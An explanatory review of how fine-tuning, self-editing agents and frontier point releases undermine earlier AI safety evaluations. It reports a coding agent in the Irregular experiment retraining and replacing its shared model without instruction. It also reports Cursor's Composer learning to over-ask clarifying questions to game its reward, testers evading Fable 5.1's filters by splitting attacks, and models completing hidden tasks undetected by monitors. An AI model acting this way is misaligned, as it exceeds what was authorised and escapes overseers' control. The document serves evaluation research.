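Dubiński and colleagues also retested the original control, in which users had a legitimate reason to request insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples passed the ordinary test, as in the first experiment, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a similar educational explanation. The rate was only 0.3% for GPT-4o, and GPT-4.1 trained on secure code did not show the effect. The original conclusion that a stated good purpose prevents the problem therefore holds only partly, and not for every model.

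Internal measurements may reveal some of what the usual questions miss. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the behavioural score was still zero. They present this as an early warning. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code already misbehaved when asked for code-like answers. The mixtures differed, so the comparison is loose, but the feature may have been detecting existing misalignment.

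### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nothing in the examples encourages harm. A developer inspecting such data would not see the warning signs that a dataset full of insecure code provides. A common explanation for the weaker refusals is that safety training comes late in a model's development and changes the weights only modestly, so further training can easily overwrite it.

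*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether safety learned more deeply survives fine-tuning better, using two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Both received ordinary safety training at the end. One had also learned from a teacher model whose original training included safety material throughout. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The average success rate of attacks rose by 11.58 percentage points in the ordinary version and by 5.00 in the other. The results suggest that more deeply learned safety does survive better, though it declined in both versions.

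Fine-tunes published online vary widely in how they affect safety. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that model and found an average safety loss of 4.9 points. But one of the eight is the version from before instruction training, which isn't a fine-tune of the tested model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and about two thirds of that comes from a single fine-tune that lost 14.2 points. Another fine-tune was 6.2 points safer than the original. A smaller group based on Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss. The sample also includes models whose makers deliberately weakened refusals, so it can't be used to estimate the typical loss from harmless training.

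Small edits can improve safety too. Han and Takahashi built a rank-1 adapter from the original model's internal activity, without training, and added it to the published fine-tunes. The adapter raised safety in the Llama group by about 8.5 points.

### Image generators

Developers of image generators use various methods to stop them from drawing nudity or violence. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, applied 11 of these methods to the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5, fine-tuned each resulting model on harmless pictures, and then tried harmful prompts. Their benchmark scores safety before the fine-tuning, how well pictures match the prompt, picture quality, and robustness, and combines the four in a harmonic mean, so that one very poor score pulls down the total. They define robustness as

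$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_h}}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the rise in the harmfulness score after fine-tuning. If nothing changes, $R$ is 0.5, and a lower value means that the model became more harmful. Six of the 11 methods show the main patterns:

| Safety method | Safety before | Robustness, full fine-tuning | Robustness, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.383 | 0.923 |
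| RECE | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.819 |
| SPM | 0.920 | 0.684 | 0.571 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.159 | 0.087 |

The exact robustness values are hard to interpret. By the published safety formula, SalUn started with a harmfulness score of only 0.2 out of 100. Even a fall to zero would give an $R$ of about 0.55, but the reported values are 0.726 and 1.000. Perhaps the two scores use different scales or test images. The values are safer to read as a ranking, which is also how Alam and colleagues advise reading the combined score.

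STEREO was almost perfectly safe before fine-tuning but ranked ninth of 11 for robustness after full fine-tuning. RECE started out less safe but ranked first. Picture quality improved with all 11 methods, so a developer who checked only whether the fine-tuning had worked would not have noticed a safety problem.

Adapters left safety more intact than full fine-tuning did for six methods, including STEREO, but less intact for four. The advantage in those six could come from shorter training rather than from adapters themselves, because the adapters trained for only one to three passes through the data, compared with 10 to 20 for full fine-tuning.

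Robustness also depended on which harmless data was used for fine-tuning. A method called ESD had a robustness of 0.684 after fine-tuning on general pictures with English captions and 0.227 after fine-tuning with Arabic ones. On a set of adversarial prompts, the model fine-tuned with English captions had a robustness of 0.020.

### When the judge misreads the answers

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) question how much of the reported damage is real. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on harmless datasets, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. They used another model, Llama Guard 3, to label the answers safe or unsafe. The table shows the share labelled unsafe for the version of each model that was best at its new task.

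| Model | Before | After school maths (GSM8K) | After science with reasoning | After multiple-choice science (ARC) | After true/false reading (BoolQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The two Qwen models look far more dangerous after fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the answers and found that training on single-letter answers had led the models to reply to unsafe requests with single letters too. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, although a reply of "C" to a request for help with a crime provides no help. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which Llama Guard misclassified as a loss of safety.

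The test could also overstate safety. Qwen 4B looks much safer after true/false training, but that training also taught it to give one-word answers. Its 5.2% result may therefore reflect useless replies as much as proper refusals.

The two middle columns are more informative because those tasks require written reasoning. The harmful share rose in four of their eight cases, by at most 1.8 points, and fell in the other four. Shang and colleagues measured a much larger effect, 11.58 points, after training on the same mathematics problems. They used a different model and different safety tests, and either difference could explain the gap.

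Changing the test can even reverse the conclusion for a single model. After mathematics training, Llama 8B was safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench benchmark but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. Changing the judge made a similar difference for Llama 1B. Between the first and last rounds of training on general instructions, its answers became less harmful by Llama Guard's ratings, but it complied with more unsafe requests by a second judge's ratings. Both results could be right, since a model can respond to a request without giving dangerous help.

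Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of coherence beside every safety score and asking safety questions in the format the fine-tuned model will be given in use. Their criticism weakens studies of refusals that report a single benchmark and a single automatic judge much more than it weakens the main results on emergent misalignment. In the work on emergent misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, Wang and colleagues replaced them with new ones, and an answer that contains a threat with a gun is unlikely to be a formatting error.

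### Which earlier tests could have predicted the effect

A high safety score before an edit is a poor guide to how well safety will hold up afterward. Among the 11 image-safety methods, the two with the lowest initial safety were also the least robust to full fine-tuning. Among the other nine, the safer methods tended to be slightly less robust, but a rank correlation of about −0.3 means little with so few cases. Shang and colleagues describe a similar problem in two language models that were both satisfactorily safe before mathematics training. After the training, one became much more compliant with harmful requests, while the other barely changed.

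Earlier tests of what a model can't do may stop holding for a more ordinary reason, which is that fine-tuning is meant to teach the model something. In the experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama 1B answered 19% of the multiple-choice science questions correctly before fine-tuning and 69% afterwards. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The first score probably understated what the model knew, because it likely lost marks for the format of its answers as well as for wrong ones.

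It is more useful to run a trial edit, in which the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model, repeats the safety tests on it, and uses the results to judge whether the planned edit is likely to be safe. Schreiber and Goldstein's results offer some support for this. They recorded whether each of 12 models became less truthful after fine-tuning on insecure code and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and the result was the same for both datasets in ten models. With so few models, this could still be chance ($p = 0.07$). The difference between English and Arabic captions also suggests that the trial data should closely resemble the real data.

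A trial edit with an adapter may use so little computation that a rule based on compute thresholds would not require a new evaluation (a later section covers such rules), so the developer has to choose to run the trial. Agents that retrain their own models could also run trial edits.

The tests should include prompts that resemble the training examples. For example, a developer who has fine-tuned a model on code would ask it ordinary moral and personal questions in a code-like format as well as in conversation. This is harder when someone else did the fine-tuning and didn't publish the data. Han and Takahashi chose their models partly for good documentation, but organisations that download a fine-tuned model often have no record of how its maker trained it. They can still compare it with the original model, but they may not know which prompts to try.

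## Agents that retrain the model they run on: SEAL, SIA and the Irregular experiment

In the fine-tuning experiments, people chose the training examples and decided when to train, but AI systems can also make these decisions. SEAL lets the model decide what to train on, and SIA lets an agent decide whether to train a model or rewrite its scaffold. In the Irregular experiment, a coding agent retrained and replaced the model it ran on, although its only instruction was to fix an application.

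### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to write *self-edits*, which are instructions for updating the model's own weights. A self-edit contains training text or a choice of ready-made data transformations. It can also contain settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. People still decide what the model should learn, and an ordinary program carries out the training.

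SEAL has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. The program trains an adapter on this text, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop teaches the model to write more useful self-edits. It generates several candidates, applies each to a separate copy of the model, and rewards the ones that improve the answers:

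$$\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE), \qquad r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better than } \theta \text{ on } \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $SE$ for the self-edit, SFT for supervised fine-tuning (training on written examples) and $\tau$ for the test questions. Zweiger and colleagues then train the model on the self-edits that earned a reward. For passages, they reward only the best candidate.

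After this training, a model that had updated itself on a passage correctly answered 47.0% of the questions about it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage text alone. Training text the model wrote itself also worked better than text written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

A second experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples. A Llama model with one billion parameters solved none of the eight test puzzles directly, so an evaluator who tested only the unmodified model would have recorded a score of zero. After outer-loop training, the model wrote five self-edits for each puzzle, and 72.5% of them (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before that training. The best human-designed configuration still did better. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with well-chosen settings, so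 the result doesn't show how SEAL would do on ARC as a whole.

When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update one model on a series of passages, its answers about the earlier passages gradually got worse. This isn't surprising, since the reward depends only on questions about the current passage. Such a reward also wouldn't penalize a model that stopped refusing harmful requests. The SEAL experiments didn't measure refusals, but in the misevolution study, self-trained models did become less safe.

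During training, Zweiger and colleagues measure every reward on the model's current weights, because a self-edit that helped one version may not help the next. This is practical when the test is a few reading questions, but a full safety evaluation is usually too slow to repeat after every update.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) is a follow-up to SEAL in which the model also chooses its update strategy. It defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure for making the system's next version better. This could include rewriting the scaffold, but in practice both SEAL and the follow-up restrict the model to training data and settings.

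### SIA: a choice between scaffold and weights

In *SIA*, Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026) use a Feedback-Agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to improve a second agent, which runs on GPT-OSS-120B. After each run, the Feedback-Agent reads the second agent's code, its scores and a complete log of its prompts, tool calls and answers. It then either rewrites the second agent's scaffold or starts a reinforcement learning run that updates a rank-32 adapter. For a weight update, it also chooses the training algorithm.

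SIA stands for "self-improving AI", but Claude's own weights never change, so only the second agent needs new tests.

Claude looks at the task and the recent scores to decide whether to edit the scaffold or train the weights, and follows no fixed rule. On all three published tasks, it began with scaffold edits and switched to training when the scores stopped rising. It also chose a training algorithm to suit each task. When the task was to write fast code for a graphics processor, most attempts failed to compile or ran slowly, so Claude chose a method that learns mainly from the rare good attempts.

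Another available algorithm penalises departures from the original model. Hebbar and colleagues associate it with tasks where the main risk is losing existing abilities. It might also preserve some of the model's earlier safety behaviour, but Claude didn't choose it for any of the three tasks.

The first task is to match each description of a Chinese criminal case to one of 191 charges. The second is to write graphics-processor code for an operation used in predicting protein structures, scored as 1,500 divided by the running time in microseconds. The third is to fill in missing values in measurements of gene activity in single cells. Higher scores are better on all three.

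| Task | First scaffold | Scaffold edits only | Scaffold edits and weight updates | Best earlier result by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Graphics-processor code | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Gene activity | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The gene task is the clearest example of an improvement that came only with the weight update. The measurements are counts, so every true value is a whole number, zero or higher. After the first weight update, the model added two lines of code that remove negative values and round the rest to whole numbers. No earlier scaffold included this step, which raised the score from 0.241 to 0.289.

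Hebbar and colleagues claim that training builds knowledge that no prompt or scaffold can supply. The rounding step is weak evidence for this, because anyone could add the two lines to the scaffold without changing the weights. It does show that a scaffold search can stall while an easy improvement remains, so an evaluator who stops working on a scaffold when scores level off may still underestimate the model.

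The other two results are less certain than they look. In the legal training, each attempt was a classification script, rewarded according to its accuracy on the 913 test cases. The 70.1% accuracy was measured on those same cases, so accuracy on new cases may well be lower.

On the graphics-processor task, the weight updates cut the running time by 91.9%, from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. But the conference version, *SIA-W*, reports a reduction of only 19% compared with scaffold edits alone. Its gains on the other two tasks are similar to those in the longer paper, at 16 percentage points and 19%. Perhaps the scaffold search produced much faster code in the conference version. If so, a better scaffold search could have achieved most of the 91.9% reduction without training.

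Hebbar and colleagues report no safety test after any of the updates, so their results can't show, for example, whether the retrained GPT-OSS-120B still refuses harmful requests.

They do discuss another risk. The scaffold edits and the weight updates both aim at the same automatic checker, and each adapts to the other, so together they may find ways to satisfy the checker that stop working when either part changes. The published results don't show how serious this is. With $w$ and $h$ for the original weights and scaffold, $w'$ and $h'$ for the new ones, and $J$ for the score, the gain on the legal task is

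$$J(w',h')-J(w,h)=\underbrace{J(w,h')-J(w,h)}_{36.5\text{ points}}+\underbrace{J(w',h')-J(w,h')}_{20.1\text{ points}}$$

This assumes that the scaffold stayed the same after the switch to training. Hebbar and colleagues don't report $J(w',h)$, the score of the retrained model in the first scaffold, so the 20.1 points may not carry over to other scaffolds. Similarly, safety evaluators could test the new weights in the old scaffold and the old weights in the new scaffold, and still miss a fault that appears only when the new weights run in the new scaffold.

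### Irregular: a repair that replaced the model

People built SEAL and SIA to train a model. Irregular, a company that studies AI security, published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* in September 2026. The paper describes a coding agent that trained a model without being instructed to. In Irregular's setup, one instance of an open-weight model powered the coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent maintained. Both instances loaded the same checkpoint.

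The application translates ordinary requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular made up for the experiment. It initially scored 0% on the test queries. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the model was one of Alibaba's Qwen series, and the researchers told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries. They added, "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." The agent could use the application's code, the evaluation and training tools, the model's weights, and the system for deploying a new version.

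The agent had set out to repair an application. It concluded that the model it shared with the application was the source of the problem, fine-tuned that model and put the new version into service. It could also have tried changing the software around the model, for instance by adding examples of kelp to the application's prompt. That would have affected only the application, whereas the new weights were also used by every later instance of the coding agent.

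Irregular found that agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and access to the weights, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. Irregular's summary gives no rates for these effects. The experiment shows that such updates can happen in a favourable environment, but companies can't use it to estimate how often they will happen in their own systems.

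In further tests, updates by agents made the model memorise sensitive information and lose a refusal it had learned, and these changes affected every service and agent that shared the model. Irregular had planted both the information and the refusal, so the tests show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

Training a model and deploying it can each be a legitimate part of an engineer's job, but Irregular is concerned that an agent can combine the two to make lasting changes that nobody has separately authorised. It recommends controls on whether an agent may change the model at all, and on how the organisation evaluates and approves the result. A simpler precaution, denying the agent permission to overwrite weights that other people are using, would also have prevented this replacement. A maintenance agent needs to read and edit the application's code, but it seldom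 needs that permission.

### Editing weights without training

Two teams reported in November 2026 that AI systems can also change weights directly, without a training run. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues gave an open 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice maths problems, and a programming workspace without training tools. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test an edit before submitting or withdrawing it.

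Under the main procedure, only three of ten sessions ended with a submitted edit. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The other two raised it by 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the 0.5-point gain was not statistically significant. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The researchers want a person to approve every model that an AI system makes in this way.

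In the other experiment, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a smaller model. Astra changed 0.016% of them, and the model's score on a 500-problem maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* explains that Astra was fixing a known bug and that the models it edited were thousands of times smaller than itself. The result is therefore weak evidence that Astra could improve its own weights.

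### Finding out which weights are in use

Evaluation records usually identify a model by name. In Irregular's system, a record would still have listed the same Qwen model after the agent replaced its weights. Everyone who used the application or the coding agent would then have relied on test results for a model that was no longer running.

The operator of such a system can detect the replacement with a cryptographic *hash*, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. If even one weight changes, the string will almost certainly change. The operator stores the hash with the test results and later compares it with the hash of the weights in use. Adapters need their own hashes, because adding one can leave the original weight file untouched. If the hashes differ, the old results need to be reviewed, but the difference doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour has changed,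 since a tiny edit and an entirely new model both produce a new string.

Customers of a hosted model can't make this check because they don't have the file. The weights may even differ between requests to the same model. Simon Willison's weblog quotes an Anthropic announcement about hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said it would make the model less effective for certain requests related to AI development by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity or applying small fine-tunes. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

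Most customers would never encounter these changes, but an outside evaluator might. Testing how well Fable 5 can do AI research means sending it requests about AI research, and some of these could trigger the safeguards. The evaluator might then mistake the weakened answers for the best the model can do.

### Products that learn from live use

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is the clearest example of a product whose weights change while its name stays the same. It has a five-hour update cycle and is trained on data from live use, a method Cursor first used on Tab, its code-completion feature. Cursor releases the new Composer checkpoints through Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model for the user.

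Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor runs a regression check before each release, which includes its own benchmark, CursorBench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes CursorBench as a test of coding with short user instructions and difficult problems, so its results are mainly evidence of ability. Jackson and colleagues also describe A/B tests, in which Cursor gave different users different versions. For Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

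Jackson and colleagues mention no safety test at either stage. Cursor may run some that the post leaves out, but neither the listed regression check nor the A/B figures would show whether an update had made Composer more willing to write malware. Cursor says in its announcement of Composer 2.5 that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style and effort calibration well. Both describe how a model tends to behave, which a coding score can easily miss.

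One of Cursor's own cases shows how far such a tendency can drift. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage Composer from asking too often. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. They write that editing rates would otherwise have dropped steeply.

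Cursor could monitor safety in a similar way, for example by giving each new checkpoint the same small set of harmful requests and plotting the refusal rate over time. This would be quick enough for a five-hour cycle, but it would miss problems that the requests don't cover.

Versions would become harder to track if Cursor also adapted Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work, another idea in the post. If Cursor did this by training separate weights, two customers could use different models under the same name on the same day, and each model would need its own safety results.

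## Updates within one model generation: checkpoints and point releases of frontier models

Cursor updates Composer's weights every few hours. Developers of the most capable general models release updates less often, but they may keep training a model after outside testers have seen it and release the result under the same name. Sometimes they add a decimal to the version number instead.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

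Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had it attack a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* states that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

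In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The earlier checkpoint had never completed Cooling Tower.

Twice as many completions looks like a large improvement, but ten runs each are too few to show one. Suppose the two checkpoints were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to choose nine runs out of 20, and 25,200 of them put exactly three successes in the first group. Fisher's exact test adds the more lopsided splits (two, one or no successes in the first group) and doubles the total to include equally large differences in the other direction:

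$$p=\frac{2\,(25{,}200+5{,}400+450+10)}{167{,}960}\approx 0.37$$

A gap at least this large would therefore appear more than a third of the time even if both checkpoints had the same true success rate. The 95% confidence intervals for the two success rates, 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, overlap widely. AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%, and a single run can use up to 100 million tokens.

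The Cooling Tower result strengthens the evidence for a difference between the checkpoints, which is now suggestive but still weak. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, the combined record is three completions in 20 runs against nine in 20, which gives a $p$ of about 0.08.

Results on other benchmarks make it more likely that the two checkpoints really differ. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen of these benchmarks into one index and treated the checkpoints as separate models. The earlier checkpoint scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The later checkpoint was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

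Epoch AI also found that the shared name had confused the public debate. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which was roughly true of the early checkpoint. But the organisations that received the model in April to secure their own software had the stronger version, so AISI's first results seem to describe a weaker model than the one already in use.

One success is enough to show that the newer checkpoint *can* complete Cooling Tower, so the statistics matter less for that claim. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial systems, but the older checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. AISI therefore cautioned in April that this failure was poor evidence about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

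AISI's other measurements show that it can be hard to find a test that separates two strong checkpoints. In April, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Average steps completed is probably a more sensitive measure than the number of completed runs, because it gives more credit to a run that fails at step 30 than to one that fails at step 5.

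In May, AISI also estimated how long a hacking task, in human working time, models can complete 80% of the time. In February, it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. AISI couldn't say how far above, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI concludes that later iterations of one model can change estimates of what frontier AI can do, without any new release.

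### Tests on snapshots that nobody released

Some of the tests reported in system cards take weeks to organise, and training continues in the meantime, so the results may come from an earlier checkpoint than the one released. Anthropic tests several snapshots (its word for checkpoints) and bases its final judgement of risk on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted.

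The most important exception concerns biological and chemical weapons. Experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help generally used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This was reasonable because a model that refuses reveals little about what it knows. Several automated tests on known biological weapons also used the earlier version, while those on novel weapons used the final one. The card's opening summary of these risks attributes all the evaluations to the final snapshot, and the exception appears only in the details that follow.

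The tested model was therefore older than the released one and lacked its refusal training. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon, partly because of weaknesses the experts had seen, such as overoptimistic plans and guesses presented as dose figures. It suspected that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version. If so, the test made the released model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic says that similar weaknesses are easy to see in the final model too, but that the mismatch modestly lowers its confidence. It says it is working to close the gap in future tests. Having a few of the same experts repeat one exercise with the final weights would be an easy partial check, at least for tasks that the model doesn't refuse.

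In the second example, the weights were final but the scaffold wasn't. Anthropic measured how Fable 5.1 handles harmful requests on its chat site using a *near-final* version of the system prompt. The difference between that version and the released prompt may have been trivial. However, the same card shows how much the prompt matters. These are the shares of harmful requests that received a harmless answer:

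| Model | Direct access, no system prompt | Chat site, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest failure rate of the four without a system prompt, at 5.33%. Adding one cuts the rate by a factor of about 11, to 0.47%, which is practically level with the best. An effect this large is reason to retest after a late edit to the prompt, which is quick for automated single-question tests.

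### One model under two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights under two names, the reverse of the Mythos Preview case. The opening section described how Anthropic chose which version to test. Which results the two versions can share is a separate question.

If tests of underlying knowledge and skill show that Mythos 5.1 can't do something with its more permissive safeguards, Fable 5.1 won't be able to do it either, because stricter safeguards don't add ability. But a failure by Fable 5.1 doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 would also fail, because Fable may have failed only because a filter stopped it.

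For hacking, though, Claude Opus 4.8 is the best guide to how Fable 5.1 performs. Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 in most of Anthropic's products. The filters that flag these requests triggered consistently across all the hacking evaluations, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and refers readers to the Opus 4.8 system card. Mythos 5.1, meanwhile, built working exploits for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts.

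That equivalence holds only for requests that the filters catch. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, and it handles those requests with its own, stronger weights. Testers from Trajectory Labs also had limited success getting past the filters by splitting attacks into requests that looked defensive or educational. In about 74 hours, they never obtained a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they obtained one with help from a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, but the sessions show that Fable's contribution to an attack isn't always the same as that of Opus 4.8.

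Results about behaviour mostly carry over. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reasoned that Fable's alignment would be similar to Mythos's because the underlying model was the same. For the 5.1 pair, it checked by repeating its automated behavioural audit with the filters switched on. In this audit, other AI models put the tested model into thousands of situations and score its behaviour. The main audit used about 4,100 investigations for each model, and the repeat used about 720.

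In the repeat, Fable 5.1 could pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, while Mythos 5.1 ran without cybersecurity filters and could not hand over to another model. The handover is a safeguard that limits what users can do with Fable 5.1, but Anthropic found that it also made Fable's behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the model that took over was sometimes less well aligned. The June reasoning was nearly right, but it was about the model's weights, and a model with different weights sometimes answers Fable's users.

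Evidence about one model's safeguards doesn't apply to a model with different safeguards. Trajectory Labs didn't find a general way around Fable's filters, but that is no reassurance about Mythos 5.1, which doesn't have the same filters. The safety of Mythos 5.1 depends more on which customers Anthropic chooses.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 came less than three months after Mythos 5. Anthropic calls it a new large language model, so it isn't necessarily Mythos 5 with a little extra training. Most of the broad risk judgements stayed the same, including those on biological weapons, and Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

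Individual results moved in both directions. The success rate on Firefox exploits rose from 88.4% for Mythos 5 to 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely to ignore explicit constraints or try to break out of its test environment. But without a system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, down from 97.09%. It was also more likely to assert things it knew to be false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when instructed to in a system prompt. A developer who carried over a single verdict of "well aligned" from Mythos 5 would have missed both the gains and the losses.

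Comparing versions is also difficult because the tests change. Anthropic updated the software for a set of virology questions with images, and the scores changed although the models had not:

| Model | Old version of the test | New version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the new version, which is slightly better than Mythos 5's score on the old version and slightly worse than its score on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. It took the same precaution with an automated jailbreaking test. After removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading the grading model, it ran the new version on three earlier models as well as on Fable 5.1.

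Outside testers also rely on evidence from earlier models, partly because they have little time. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days to judge how well it could automate AI research. METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and its knowledge of previous models, and added three tests of its own. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, though METR thinks that Anthropic may have trained its models for similar tasks. It remained below expert level in the other two tests, which needed more judgement. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The three tests were useful because they could have contradicted expectations based on earlier models, as the training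 contest partly did.

### A rating that changed without a new model

Anthropic rated the risk that its models cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour as "very low" when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" when it released Opus 5.5 in September. The rating had already changed before Opus 5.5 came out, so the change does not by itself show that Opus 5.5 behaves worse.

Anthropic assessed the risk of Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had rated as very low risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of 15 July and raised the rating to "low". Anthropic explains in the Mythos 5.1 card that it did so because of greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. It believed its arguments probably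 still supported a lower rating for the models in question.

So the weights stayed the same while confidence in the evidence about them fell. That loss of confidence affects every version that depends on the same arguments. If Opus 5's rating was carried over from Fable 5, a reason to doubt Fable 5's rating is also a reason to doubt Opus 5's, even without a new test on either.

Mythos 5.1 inherited the "low" rating in a similar way. Anthropic made its case in the August report as a series of numbered claims, and it checked which of them had become weaker for the new model. The first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden task on a computer system undetected, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview.

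Anthropic answers that its monitoring has improved as well, because Claude Opus 4.8 has replaced Opus 4.6 as the main model that reviews activity afterwards. The relevant comparison is then between each model and the monitor of its time:

| Model and monitor | Undetected, thinking off | Undetected, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, watched by Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1, watched by Opus 4.8 | 22% | 13.9% |

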